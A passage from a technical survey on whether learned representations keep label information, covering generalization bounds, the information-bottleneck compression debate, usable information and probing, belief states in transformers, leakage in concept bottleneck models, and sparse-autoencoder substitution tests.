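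They prove two bounds that avoid the problem. If the encoder does not depend on the training set, the gap is of order √((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n), up to logarithmic factors, where I(X;T|Y) is the information T carries about the input once the label is known. If the encoder is learned from the training set, the bound also includes the information the encoder contains about that set. The first bound applies to a classifier trained on top of an encoder, such as CLIP, that was trained on other data. It does not cover Tavakoli and Bose's frozen network, which was trained on the same images as the compressors.

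Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, object that bounds of this kind are uninformative in most realistic settings, because I(X;T) can be infinite for a deterministic network. They replace I(X;T) with a description length, which is the divergence of the representations of the training set and an equally large test set from a reference that treats examples with the same label alike. For a network without training errors, their bound is roughly the description length divided by n. An earlier bound used the square root of that ratio, so when the ratio is 0.01, the new bound is about 1% instead of 10%.

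They also used the description length as a training penalty. The reference combines several normal distributions, which the network learns during training, so that it can fit clusters that a single normal distribution cannot. This method classified better than the variational bottleneck on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the description length of a network's weights limits the encoder term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound. They estimate that length from the training run, in which the network receives the training set in 40 blocks of increasing size and predicts the labels of each block before training on them. The "prequential regret" is the total log loss of these predictions minus the final network's log loss on the whole training set.

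Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in log loss, while I(X;T|Y), averaged over layers, had a correlation of 0.21. Their rank correlations with the gap were close, at 0.88 and 0.85.

However, the guarantee that Yang and colleagues derive from the regret always allows a test error rate of 100%. The proof also accounts for the information needed to specify which examples were in the training set. With m training and n test examples, it can therefore rule out only outcomes less likely than 1 in C(m+n, m), the number of possible splits. A split that puts errors on every test example is at least that likely, so the proof cannot rule it out. This leaves the correlation as the evidence for the regret.

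### Estimating the deficit on held-out data

None of these bounds measures the deficit of a particular representation, so the practical course is to estimate it on data that played no part in training:

1. Set aside labelled examples before training anything.
2. Train one predictor on T and the strongest available predictor on X.
3. Compute the log loss of both on the held-out examples and subtract.
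4. Get the standard error from the differences on individual examples, since the two losses rise and fall together.

Apart from sampling noise, the estimate equals the deficit plus the first predictor's error minus the second's, so it can be too high or too low. Tavakoli and Bose, who warn that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, estimated the deficit of their frozen networks this way and got 0.009 nats on MNIST, 0.025 on SVHN, −0.001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.011 on STL-10. The CIFAR-10 estimate is too low, since a true deficit is never negative.

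The CIFAR-10 figure is misleading for a bigger reason. The classifiers there had an accuracy of about 59%, but the network trained on raw images in Dubois and colleagues' comparison reached 96.7%. By Fano's inequality, an error rate of 3.3% means that H(Y|X) is at most 0.31 bits. H(Y|T) in bits is at least twice the best error rate from T, which is about 0.82 bits here if no decoder can do much better than 59% from the ten probabilities. The real deficit would then be at least half a bit. The estimate was too low because the predictor on X was a small network trained on the same few images, and it was about as weak as the predictor on T.

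## Testing whether a network's layer keeps the label information

The held-out comparison of log losses works for any representation, including a hidden layer of a trained network. For many layers, however, one can prove without testing that no information is lost. This is of limited use, because the same is true of untrained networks.

### Why many layers are sufficient in principle

An ordinary layer computes its output without randomness. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the layer's units apply a strictly increasing function such as tanh, and the input has finitely many possible values, then different inputs give different outputs for all weights except a set of probability zero. Outside that set, I(X;T) equals H(X) and the information deficit is zero for every label. If the input is continuous, I(X;T)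 is infinite.

Even a narrow layer can keep all the information in its input. Suppose the inputs are all 4,096 patterns of 12 bits and the layer is a single tanh unit with random weights. The 4,096 weighted sums all differ, so the unit's output identifies the input if it is recorded to enough decimal places. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums. Ordinary ReLU units output zero for every negative sum, so they can give different inputs the same output.

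*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for transformers, the networks behind current language models. The representation is the vector that the model computes at the last token of a prompt. For any two different prompts, the distance between their vectors is a very smooth function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The first case is impossible because some weights give the two prompts different vectors. The proof then shows that gradient descent cannot move randomly initialised weights into the set where the vectors are equal.

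Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion pairs per test, and found no two that matched. A second program recovered prompts one token at a time, trying possible next tokens until the computed vector matched the recorded one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the small model GPT-2 without error, but it needed the vectors at every position, not just the last.

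A test based on exact mutual information would therefore pass all of these layers. The measurement depends on what the network has learned only if we limit either the precision of T or the power of the predictor that reads it. Researchers tried limiting precision first.

### The dispute over compression during training

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a network of tanh units to give a binary label to each of the 4,096 patterns. Its seven hidden layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. They divided the range of each unit into bins, treated outputs in the same bin as equal, and tracked I(X;T) and I(T;Y) during training.

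Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. During the rest of training, the layers slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and believed that the compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

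Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed all of these claims. They reproduced the two phases with tanh units, but the compression disappeared when they switched to ReLU units. The same happened in larger networks trained on MNIST, except in the final layer, which still used sigmoidal units.

Their explanation uses a single tanh unit. The input x comes from a standard normal distribution, the unit outputs tanh(wx), and 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1. Because the input determines the bin, the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the bin.

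| Weight w | Outputs | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | bunched around 0 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | spread across the range | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | nearly all close to −1 or 1 | 1.15 bits |

The unit is one-to-one in all three rows. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information first rises and then falls towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its binned information keeps rising.

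Saxe and colleagues then trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of sampling them in batches, and saw comparable compression. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising. As the original idea predicted, when only part of the input mattered for the label, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. But this happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could still rise.

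Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and use. A little noise hardly affects performance. An MNIST network made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 with a level of 0.5.

In these noisy networks, I(X;T) fell during training in some cases, and it always tracked how tightly the layer's outputs for different inputs clustered. In the smallest example, one tanh unit learns to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. If the four inputs are equally likely and their outputs are far apart compared with the noise, T holds 2 bits of information about X. If the first three outputs move so close together that the noise hides their differences, T holds only 0.81 bits.

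Binning measures the same clustering in networks without noise. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the original experiment with smaller bins, the curves converged to a constant 12 bits, which is H(X). The layers had therefore lost no information, and the original curves had tracked inputs with the same label moving closer together.

### Compression measurements since then

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the results as mixed. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information. A 2023 analysis of VGG16, a large image network, found both a fitting phase and a compression phase on CIFAR-10.

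Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the measurements to language models, with the preceding text as the input and the text that follows as the label. They scaled each activation vector to length one, assigned it softly to a fixed set of random directions, and computed the entropy of the average assignment. Since long passages rarely repeat, they represented the preceding and following text with at most four tokens each.

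The open model OLMo2 with 7 billion parameters went through both phases. Its estimated information about the following text rose first, and its information about the preceding text fell later, around the time its prediction loss levelled off. The 32-billion version behaved the same way. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the theoretical limit.

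When Conklin and colleagues described the text by three or four tokens, the information about the following text fell too. They suggest this happens because the two sides of a passage are so similar that a model can hardly compress one without also compressing the other.

Across 47 finished models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated at 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. This does not show that compression causes good performance, since the models differ in many other ways.

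The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same data, which is all Conklin and colleagues claim. Their method is a form of binning, so by Goldfeld and colleagues' argument it measures clustering. The fall in estimated information is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' result that the last vector identifies the whole prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also gives a reason to expect little real loss, because transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and tend to inhibit compression.

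### Usable information

The alternative is to keep T exact and limit the predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a stated class of predictors can extract. Let V be the class, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor f in V gives label y the probability f[x](y) when it sees input x, and f[∅](y) when it sees nothing. Write

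H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of log₂ (1/f[x](y)) over all f in V,

H_V(Y) = lowest average of log₂ (1/f[∅](y)) over all f in V.

The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information, I_V(X→Y), measures how much the input X lowers the best log loss that predictors in a class V can achieve on the label Y. For any label distribution that a predictor in V can output, V must also contain a predictor that outputs it for every input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V(X→Y) is the ordinary mutual information.

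Xu and colleagues use encryption to show how the two quantities differ. Suppose a spam filter receives emails encrypted with a fixed RSA key. Half the emails are spam, and V contains only classifiers that count words. As noted earlier, encryption with a fixed key loses no information about the label. But counting strings of scrambled characters doesn't help detect spam, so the best classifier in V ignores the email, and the usable information is about zero.

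If we decrypt the emails and the best word-counting classifier then has a log loss of 0.3 bits, the usable information is 0.7 bits. Decryption is a computation on the encrypted email, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise the mutual information. Mutual information is defined by the best possible predictor, which could do the decryption itself. Decrypting the emails beforehand helps a word-counting classifier because it cannot do that step.

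The earlier example of two random signs shows the same effect without cryptography. The label is their product, flipped 10% of the time. Logistic regression on the two signs does no better than guessing, so the signs have zero usable information for it. Logistic regression on the product extracts 0.53 bits, which is all the information the signs contain about the label. A layer of a network can likewise have much more usable information than the raw input.

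Usable information is also easier to estimate. For many classes of predictors with limited complexity, Xu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. By contrast, in one of their experiments on noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples for their guarantee on the estimate of I(X;T) to hold. They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result.

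A probe is a small predictor trained on a frozen representation, and its log loss limits the information deficit:

ε = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|T) ≤ log loss of any probe on T.

If a probe on a layer reaches an expected log loss of 0.05 bits, the layer has lost at most 0.05 bits of the information X carries about the label, no matter how well the best predictor from X does. This bound is loose when labels are noisy. In the running example, even a perfect probe on the three-cell representation has a log loss of 0.583 bits, so the bound on the deficit is 0.583 bits, although the deficit is zero.

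### The probing procedure

For noisy labels, one needs a comparison with the input. The held-out test from the previous section supplies it, and a layer calls for four additions:

1. Freeze the network and train several probes on T: a linear one, then a small neural network, then a larger one. Compare each with the predictor on X.
2. Train another predictor that sees both X and T. If its log loss is lower than that of the predictor on X, compare the probes with it instead.
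3. Shuffle the labels of the probes' training examples and train the probes again. Their accuracy on correctly labelled test examples should fall to chance.
4. Repeat the probing on the same network with random weights, to see what training contributed.

Giving the predictor both X and T helps prevent the mistake in the previous section, where a weak predictor on X made a lossy representation look sufficient. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) use this kind of comparison in *Data Checklist* to test features of text datasets. They call a feature sufficient if giving the predictor the whole input as well as the feature lowers the log loss by less than a chosen tolerance.

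Whether a representation counts as sufficient can depend on that tolerance. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, the full tweets had 0.649 bits of usable information about the label for a small language model, and a list of offensive words had 0.563. The words are sufficient if the tolerance is 0.1 bits but not if it is 0.01.

If a probe on T predicts the label as well as a near-optimal predictor from X, the layer keeps nearly all the label information in a form that this kind of probe can read. If only the largest probe succeeds, the information is present but a small predictor can't use it. Neither result shows that the network itself uses the information.

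A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. According to Sevetlidis, the information may be absent, the probe may be too weak, it may have too few examples, or its training may have failed. A one-to-one layer cannot lose the information except through rounding. In practice, a series of probes of increasing size is more informative than any single probe. If the log loss keeps falling as the probes grow, the larger probes are performing computation that the earlier layers did not.

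Training a probe on shuffled labels checks the procedure, not the layer. If that probe still beats chance, there is probably a mistake in how the examples were split or scored.

### Probing encoders whose sufficient representation is known

Sevetlidis trained networks on the distribution of signs and levels described earlier, in which the sign alone determines the best guess but the probability of the label depends on both. The networks saw a noisy list of numbers in which the sign was easy to detect and the level harder. Some learned to output the best guess and others the probability, and each kind had a version with a narrow representation and one with a wide representation. One wide network kept its random weights. Sevetlidis then froze the networks and trained probes on their representations.

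| Network | Sign | Level (chance 20%) | Sign and level (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, tight | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Best guess, wide | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Probability, tight | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Random weights, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |

These are average accuracies over 30 runs. All the trained networks kept the sign, which is needed to minimize the error rate. The tight network trained on the best guess kept almost nothing else that the probes could read, so it came close to the coarsest sufficient representation. The wide version kept some of the level, even though its training did not reward this. Training on the probability made the combination of sign and level much easier to read.

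The third row also shows that a probe can fail even when the layer contains the information. The probe for sign and level together was right 47.7% of the time, so ignoring the sign in its answers would give the correct level at least that often. But the probe trained directly on the level was right only 27.6% of the time. One likely reason is that a network trained on probabilities arranges inputs in order of probability. This puts the two signs of the highest level at opposite ends, and a simple probe cannot easily give both ends the same answer.

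The experiment does not measure how much label information each network lost. The observations are noisy, so even the best predictor from the input would sometimes get the level wrong, and the comparison includes no probe trained on the observations.

### Species, genus and family

Sevetlidis repeated the comparison with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The data covered 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images and 10 test images per species. Each encoder started as a ResNet-18 image network pretrained on ImageNet and learned to predict the family, the genus or the species. Wide representations had 512 numbers and bottlenecks had 64. Sevetlidis then trained linear probes to predict all three labels from each frozen representation.

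| Representation | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, wide | 20.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Pretrained, no further training | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Trained on family, bottleneck | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Trained on family, wide | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained on genus, wide | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on species, bottleneck | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |
| Trained on species, wide | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

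The family bottleneck gave the best family accuracy, but a probe predicted species from it correctly only 31.5% of the time, against 54.2% for the wide encoder trained on species. Training on family also made species harder to predict than from the pretrained network. With shuffled species labels, the probe's accuracy was 0.2% to 0.4%, about chance.

Even the family bottleneck kept more information than the family alone. If it had recorded the family perfectly and nothing else, the best strategy would be to name one species for each family, which would be right for 40 of the 277 species, or 14.4% of the test images. The probe's accuracy was more than twice that.

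A direct probe for family on the wide species encoder reached only 78.1% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the family bottleneck, even though a species determines its family. Adding up the species probe's probabilities within each family raised the accuracy to 81.4%. A direct probe can therefore understate what a representation contains on real images too.

### Belief states in transformers

A layer is easier to check when the sufficient representation is known exactly. One can arrange this by generating text from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. It is closely related to the causal states described earlier.

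Suppose a process repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. At the start, a reader gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3 of being next. If the first token is 1, it came either from the second step, which always emits 1, or from the random step, which does so half the time. The first explanation is twice as likely, so the reader believes with probability 2/3 that a random bit is next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 is next. If the next token is also 1, it rules out the fixed 0, and the reader knows exactly where the process is.

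Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token and still differ, as in the repeating cycle 0, 0, 1 described earlier. After the tokens 0, 1, the next token must be the random bit. After 1, 0, it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 only in the first case.

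In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes to predict the next token. They then fitted a linear map to predict the correct belief state from activations in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

In a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The linear map recovered this pattern from the final layer, even when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method had not produced the pattern.

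In a second process, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 exactly when they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented them well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the represented beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The final layer only has to give the next token, so the network can merge beliefs there that earlier layers keep apart. Testing only the last layer would have suggested that the network had lost information about the future.

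These processes had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. In natural language, the belief state would need more dimensions than the activations have, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the beliefs that the linear map extracts.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in existing language models. They gave long sequences from hidden Markov models to Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers, without training it further. A linear probe with enough dimensions could read the correct belief state almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

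They then ran the model on one sequence and replaced its activations, at one layer and position, with those from a sequence that leads to a different belief. If the model uses the belief there, its prediction should change to match. This worked in later layers, even with the smallest change that switched the probe's output to the new belief. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, replacing the whole activation in the first three layers failed to redirect the prediction, although the probe could already recover the belief from those layers. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, the probe also succeeded but the replacement failed completely.

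Dai and colleagues concluded that the models' predictions rely on approximations based on the last few tokens, even where using a longer history would improve them. The belief state may therefore be readable in the activations even when the model's predictions are less accurate than that belief state would allow.

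## Testing whether a human-readable description keeps the label information

A probe tests what a predictor can read from a layer, but people often want a description they can read themselves. Some explanations replace the input, or an activation inside a network, with a list of named concepts, a few active features or a short passage of text. Each of these is a lossy representation, so we can again ask whether the merging keeps the label information.

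| Explanation | What it merges | What plays the part of the label | Usual measure of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | inputs with the same concept values | the true label | accuracy or information lost compared with the full input |
| Sparse features | activations with the same reconstruction | the next token of a text | rise in the model's log loss |
| Extracted passage | texts with the same passage | the class that the model predicted from the full text | fall in the model's probability for that class |

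### The true label and the model's own output

The definition of sufficiency applies to any label, including a model's output. A description used for prediction needs to keep the information about the true label, but one used to explain a model needs to keep the information about the model's output, including its mistakes.

In the running example, suppose a model outputs the right probability for every input except e, to which it gives 0.90 instead of 0.10. The merging {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} is still sufficient for the true label but not for the model's output, because the model gives e and f different probabilities. Suppose instead that a cruder model outputs 0.75 for a, b, c and d and 0.10 for e and f. The merging {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} determines this model's output exactly but loses 0.114 bits of information about the true label.

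A simplified version of a model can predict the true labels better than the model does and still describe the model inaccurately. Suppose the true probability of label 1 is 0.75, the model outputs 0.95, and the simplified version outputs 0.75. The simplified version's log loss on true labels is 0.325 bits lower than the model's, but its output diverges from the model's by 0.208 bits.

### Concept bottlenecks and missing concepts

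A concept bottleneck model predicts a label in two steps. A concept encoder scores each named concept, such as "black wings" in a photograph of a bird. A label predictor, often a linear one, then predicts the label from the scores alone. A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one and get a new prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list of concepts complete if I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, where C is the true values of the concepts. I(Y;X|C) is the information deficit with C as the representation. If the list is incomplete, some inputs with different label distributions have the same concept values, so a label predictor that receives only those values must give them the same prediction.

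*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers knew which concept was missing. Models classified pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers chose the rule linking body parts to type, and one relevant part was the foot, which could be pointy or flat. Feet came in ten subtypes, but the training sample contained only six. A second concept list therefore named those six subtypes instead of the general shape, as annotators working from that sample might have done.

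In the test set, 40% of the robots had a foot subtype that was not on the list. All six foot concepts were false for these robots, so the concepts did not distinguish those with pointy feet from those with flat feet. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list included the general foot shape, the figures were 91% and 93%. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% overall, about two points more than the fully corrected model with the list that lacked foot shape.

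A common completeness score is the share of above-chance performance that a predictor keeps when it receives only the concepts. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) compares concept scores with the network's full internal representation and reports 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on chest X-rays and 0.92 on rotated digits. On the rotated digits, the concepts often failed to distinguish open-topped 4s from nearly vertical 7s, because the annotation scheme treated every 7 as having a diagonal stroke. This comparison cannot reveal label information that the internal representation has already lost.

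### Label information hidden in graded scores

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of concept bottleneck model on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which name parts of objects. Three pass yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, and the other three pass graded representations.

| What the label predictor receives | Accuracy |
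|---|---|
| True yes-or-no concepts | about 12% |
| Predicted yes-or-no concepts | 9–10% |
| Graded concept representations | 71–75% |
| No bottleneck (ordinary network) | 77% |

Many classes share the same parts, so the true concepts cannot separate them. If all classes were equally common, sorting them into about 19 groups and naming one class per group would give 12% accuracy. The 40 concepts reach only about 0.15 on the completeness score above. The graded models are about 60 percentage points more accurate, so their scores must carry label information that the true concepts lack, which researchers call leakage. Concept accuracy does not reveal leakage, since all six models got 98% or 99% of the concepts right.

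The running example shows how this can happen. Let the concept be "one of a, b, c or d", and suppose the encoder gives a score of 0.99 to a and b, 0.80 to c and d, and 0.05 to e and f. Thresholding the score at 0.5 gives the correct concept value for every input. But the score also separates the three pairs, so it has 0.414 bits of information about the label, while the concept has only 0.300. Training for label accuracy rewards an encoder for spreading its scores like this.

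Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the excess for each concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

where Ĉᵢ is the learned score and Cᵢ the true value, and average over the concepts. In the running example, CTL is 0.11. Since the measure takes concepts one at a time, it can miss label information that only a combination of scores reveals, as in the earlier example where the label depends on the product of two signs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead sorts the concepts by their correlation with the label, starting with the weakest, and checks whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true values do. Its example is a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the score for "young" and uses it to predict "male". Any such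 measure also depends on its estimator. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their estimates, with the tree-based method XGBoost the most reliable.

A more direct test is to replace the scores with the true concept values. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on simple 3D shapes, both with 100% concept accuracy and 100% label accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model kept its 100% label accuracy, but the other's fell by 67 points because its label predictor had relied on the leaked information. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

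The true values may differ from the model's answers, so a fall in accuracy could have other causes. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, which leaves its concept predictions unchanged. They used concepts that CLIP had labelled automatically. Replacing the scores with true values cut the standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, and replacing them with the model's own answers cut it by a similar amount. The label predictor had therefore been using the exact scores.

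### Remedies for leakage and what they cost

Passing on only yes-or-no values blocks the leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc information bottleneck. The restriction barely lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is good. On CUB, a set of bird photographs with 112 concepts, Alshami and colleagues' yes-or-no models reached 72–73% accuracy, against 73% for the ordinary network. On PartImageNet, however, the restriction lowers accuracy by more than 60 points.

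A heavier training penalty for wrong concepts also reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levelled off above zero, and that very heavy penalties could make the model worse at learning the label. Adding the missing concepts addresses the cause of leakage, but someone has to annotate each new concept for every example. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several predictors on the true concepts first. If even flexible predictors do poorly and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

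Espinosa Zarlenga would rather give the extra information a place of its own. In an experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts, the model passed 500 unnamed activations to the label predictor along with the 22 scores. Training included an extra penalty, the label loss when the true concept values replace the scores. If R stands for the unnamed activations, the smallest value of this penalty is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

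The first term on the right is fixed, so training pushes R to hold the label information that C lacks. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. It still became more accurate when users corrected concepts, whereas a model of the same design without the extra penalty did not.

The drawback is that a person who reads the 22 scores cannot work out the prediction. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts found in a biopsy. If the model also encodes signs of metastasis in those concepts, a clinician cannot check its reasoning, and correcting a concept may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to that concept's meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. Here Espinosa Zarlenga confuses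 the model's output with the true label, because the scores of a model without leakage determine its output but not the label. The choice is therefore between scores that let a reader work out the model's output and scores that keep more of the information about the label.

### Substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector inside a model. Its encoder turns the vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number is the strength of an active feature, a learned direction that researchers hope has a recognisable meaning. The decoder adds up the active directions to reconstruct the original vector.

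The substitution test for a language model has three steps:

1. Run the model on new text and record its log loss on each next token.
2. Run it again with the reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the difference the splice cost. If it is 0.1 nats, the probability the model gives the actual next token is about 10% lower on geometric average.

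Researchers usually report a normalised version. They run the model a third time with zeros in place of the activation, which gives a loss H₀, and compute

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H),

where H is the loss of the unmodified model and H* the loss with the reconstruction. This is the definition in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. A score of 1 means no rise in loss, and a score below 0 means that the reconstruction is worse than zeros, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains.

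Suppose the loss is 3 nats for the unmodified model, 3.1 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The score is then 0.989. If the reconstruction raised the loss to 3.9 nats, the score would still be 0.90, although the probability of the actual next token would have fallen by 59%. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million examples scored 0.995 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.997. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) instead divides the rise in loss by the unmodified model's loss, which gives 3.3% for the reconstruction with a loss of 3.1 nats and 30% for the one with 3.9.

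Neither version measures the information deficit, because the only predictor in the test is the rest of the network. Rotating every activation in the same way would lose no information, but the later layers could no longer use the result. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) therefore trains new linear predictors on both the activations and the reconstructions and compares their predictions. Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. In each pair, one autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct the activations, and the other was also penalized for changing the linear predictors' outputs. Reconstruction errors differed by at most 0.3% within each pair, but the penalty reduced the change in the linear predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%. Autoencoders with nearly the same reconstruction error can therefore differ in which label information they keep.

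### Large errors behind a small average rise

The autoencoders trained with Deshpande's penalty also passed a test of how much they changed the model's output, on average, on ordinary text. But they did worse on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something.

*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a starker case in a model that takes both images and text. Its sparse autoencoders had a competitive loss-recovered score on image descriptions. On multiple-choice questions about images, replacing the image tokens' activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the activations of all tokens brought accuracy close to chance and made the answers incoherent. The paper suggests this is probably because the autoencoders had learned mostly from image descriptions and simple instructions.

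The average can also hide errors within one kind of text. A mean rise of 0.1 nats could come from a rise of 10 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that the size of the reconstruction error is largely predictable from the activation, and that larger autoencoders mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. A bigger autoencoder may therefore improve the average without fixing the worst contexts.

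Variance explained, the other standard score, has a similar weakness. In many models, a few very large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage from substitution by up to 44%. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that a standard autoencoder matched a newer design on overall variance explained but failed on the tokens with the largest activations.

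The highest percentiles of the rise in loss per token and the accuracy on specific tasks are worth reporting alongside the average rise. To test whether the reconstruction preserves the model's output, one should also measure the divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction, because the loss on real text can stay the same even when these probabilities change.

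### Predicting from an extracted passage

An extracted passage, or rationale, is the part of a text that supposedly accounts for a model's prediction. The usual test deletes everything else and runs the model again. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives, from the full text x, to the class it predicts, and let s(x_R) be its probability for the same class from the passage alone. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the score, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced under the name sufficiency, as

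s(x) − s(x_R),

with lower values better. If a model gives a restaurant review a 95% probability of being negative, and gives "ruined the evening" alone 70%, the score is 0.25. The score is negative if the rest of the text was pulling the model away from its prediction.

The formula does not include the true label, so if the review is actually positive, a passage that reproduces the model's mistake still scores well.

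This score also differs from the information deficit. Suppose a method extracts the words "forty minutes" from 100 reviews, and the model gives each of those reviews a 90% probability of being negative. The passage then determines the model's output exactly, so its deficit for that output is zero. But a model trained on whole reviews may never have been trained on a two-word one. If it gives the fragment a 50% probability of being negative, the score is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, which looks like a serious loss.

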